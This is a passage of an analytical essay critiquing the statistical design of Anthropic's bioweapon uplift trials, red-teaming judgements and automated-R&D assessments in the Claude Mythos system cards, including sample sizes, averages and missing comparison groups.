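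Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes two later trials with PhD-level biologists. In the first, everyone had 16 hours to write the same virology protocol. Graders counted how many of 18 possible critical failures each protocol contained. Any one of these would make the procedure fail. Twelve people with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 failures, compared with 6.6 for ten people with the older Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview group also did significantly better than the six people who had only the internet.

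Anthropic had decided to treat the result as notable if the average fell below 1.8. Anthropic doesn't report in the card whether anyone withdrew after starting, but dropouts could hardly have changed whether the result met this threshold, because at least 17 more people able to write flawless protocols would have had to leave. Dropouts could more easily have affected the comparison with six internet users, because one or two missing people could change their average considerably.

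An average is also a questionable benchmark for security, because one person can succeed completely even when the average is poor. If one protocol had no critical failures and the other eleven averaged 4.7, the overall average would still be 4.3. That didn't happen in this trial, where the best protocol had two critical failures.

The second trial had a benchmark better suited to that concern. Ten participants had up to 16 hours with Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic scenario, and even one credible plan that the model had substantially improved would have counted as notable. None qualified. But if one in ten such people could produce such a plan, a group of ten would still include none of them about 35% of the time. At the usual 95% level, zero out of ten is compatible with a true rate as high as 26%.

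Graders in the second trial noted that the model had elaborated unworkable concepts that users proposed, so participants had some choice. Some of the failures may therefore reflect the participants' poor ideas. Those failures are a realistic guide to how attackers would do only if attackers would start with equally poor ideas. The card doesn't describe a group without AI, so readers can't tell whether the model improved or worsened participants' choices.

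### From trials to expert judgement

Anthropic has also changed the questions it asks. Its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has separate thresholds for known and novel weapons. Version 3.3, which took effect on 26 May 2026, revised the threshold for novel weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the old threshold covered AI that can "significantly help" threat actors, while the new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise.

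These wordings call for different comparisons. To find out whether AI significantly helps, researchers can compare people with and without it. To find out whether it can replace a specialist, they need to compare a team that has AI with a team that has the specialist. A model could help people a great deal without being able to replace a specialist. Anthropic has said that its models may give relevant threat actors significant uplift without meeting the new threshold.

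The Anthropic system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, includes an exercise closer to the second comparison. Five teams, each pairing a PhD biologist with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to solve the same defensive problem in plant disease. Two teams had specialists in the field and three had generalists. The specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. This suggests that generalists with AI can come close to specialists with AI. Because all five teams had AI, the exercise doesn't measure how much it helped either kind, although seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without AI.

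The card relies heavily on red teaming, in which experts probe a model for dangerous abilities and rate how much it helps. Experts can explore many routes, as an attacker would, but their ratings depend on judgement rather than a comparison group. Two chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1 as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it zero. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees that the model probably doesn't cross the novel-weapons threshold, but objects that the decision may rest on fewer than ten experts and that Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment.

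Anthropic says it may omit uplift trials for models that don't push the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its assessment. This is reasonable for known weapons, because Anthropic already treats its recent models as having crossed the threshold for those weapons and applies the matching protections. The argument is weaker for novel weapons, where Anthropic still has to show that a model is below the threshold.

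The difference between speed and value matters in these frameworks too. Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5.1 doesn't pose the risks of automated research partly because it has not seen AI cause a sustained doubling in the pace of its AI progress. In METR's survey, the median estimates were 3 times for speed, which is above a doubling, and 1.4 to 2 times for value, which is at or below it. Even the value figure is only a proxy for a company's overall progress, which also depends on things such as how its staff work together. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees in an earlier assessment.

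### What developers disclose about task choice

Anthropic's accounts of its exercises give more detail about the tasks than about what participants did with them:

| Exercise | Who chose the task | Comparison group | Figures for people who skipped work or left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-acquisition plans | Anthropic, though planning may involve choosing a route | Internet only | None |
| Virology protocol | Anthropic | Internet only, and an older model | None, only the numbers graded |
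| Catastrophic scenarios | Participants proposed at least some concepts | None described | None |
| Plant-disease exercise | The organisers | Specialists who also had AI | None |

One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees complained that system cards often don't state whether participants had a day or a week. The Mythos Preview card is more informative here, giving the hours allowed, the number of days and the size of each group. It also includes the caveat that the people who tested an earlier model had four days instead of three.

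Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* says that developers' methods and results are often opaque, and that the danger of spreading harmful information probably isn't the full explanation. That danger is a good reason to withhold a grading rubric or a participant's plan, but not the number of people in each group who started, left early or handed in nothing.
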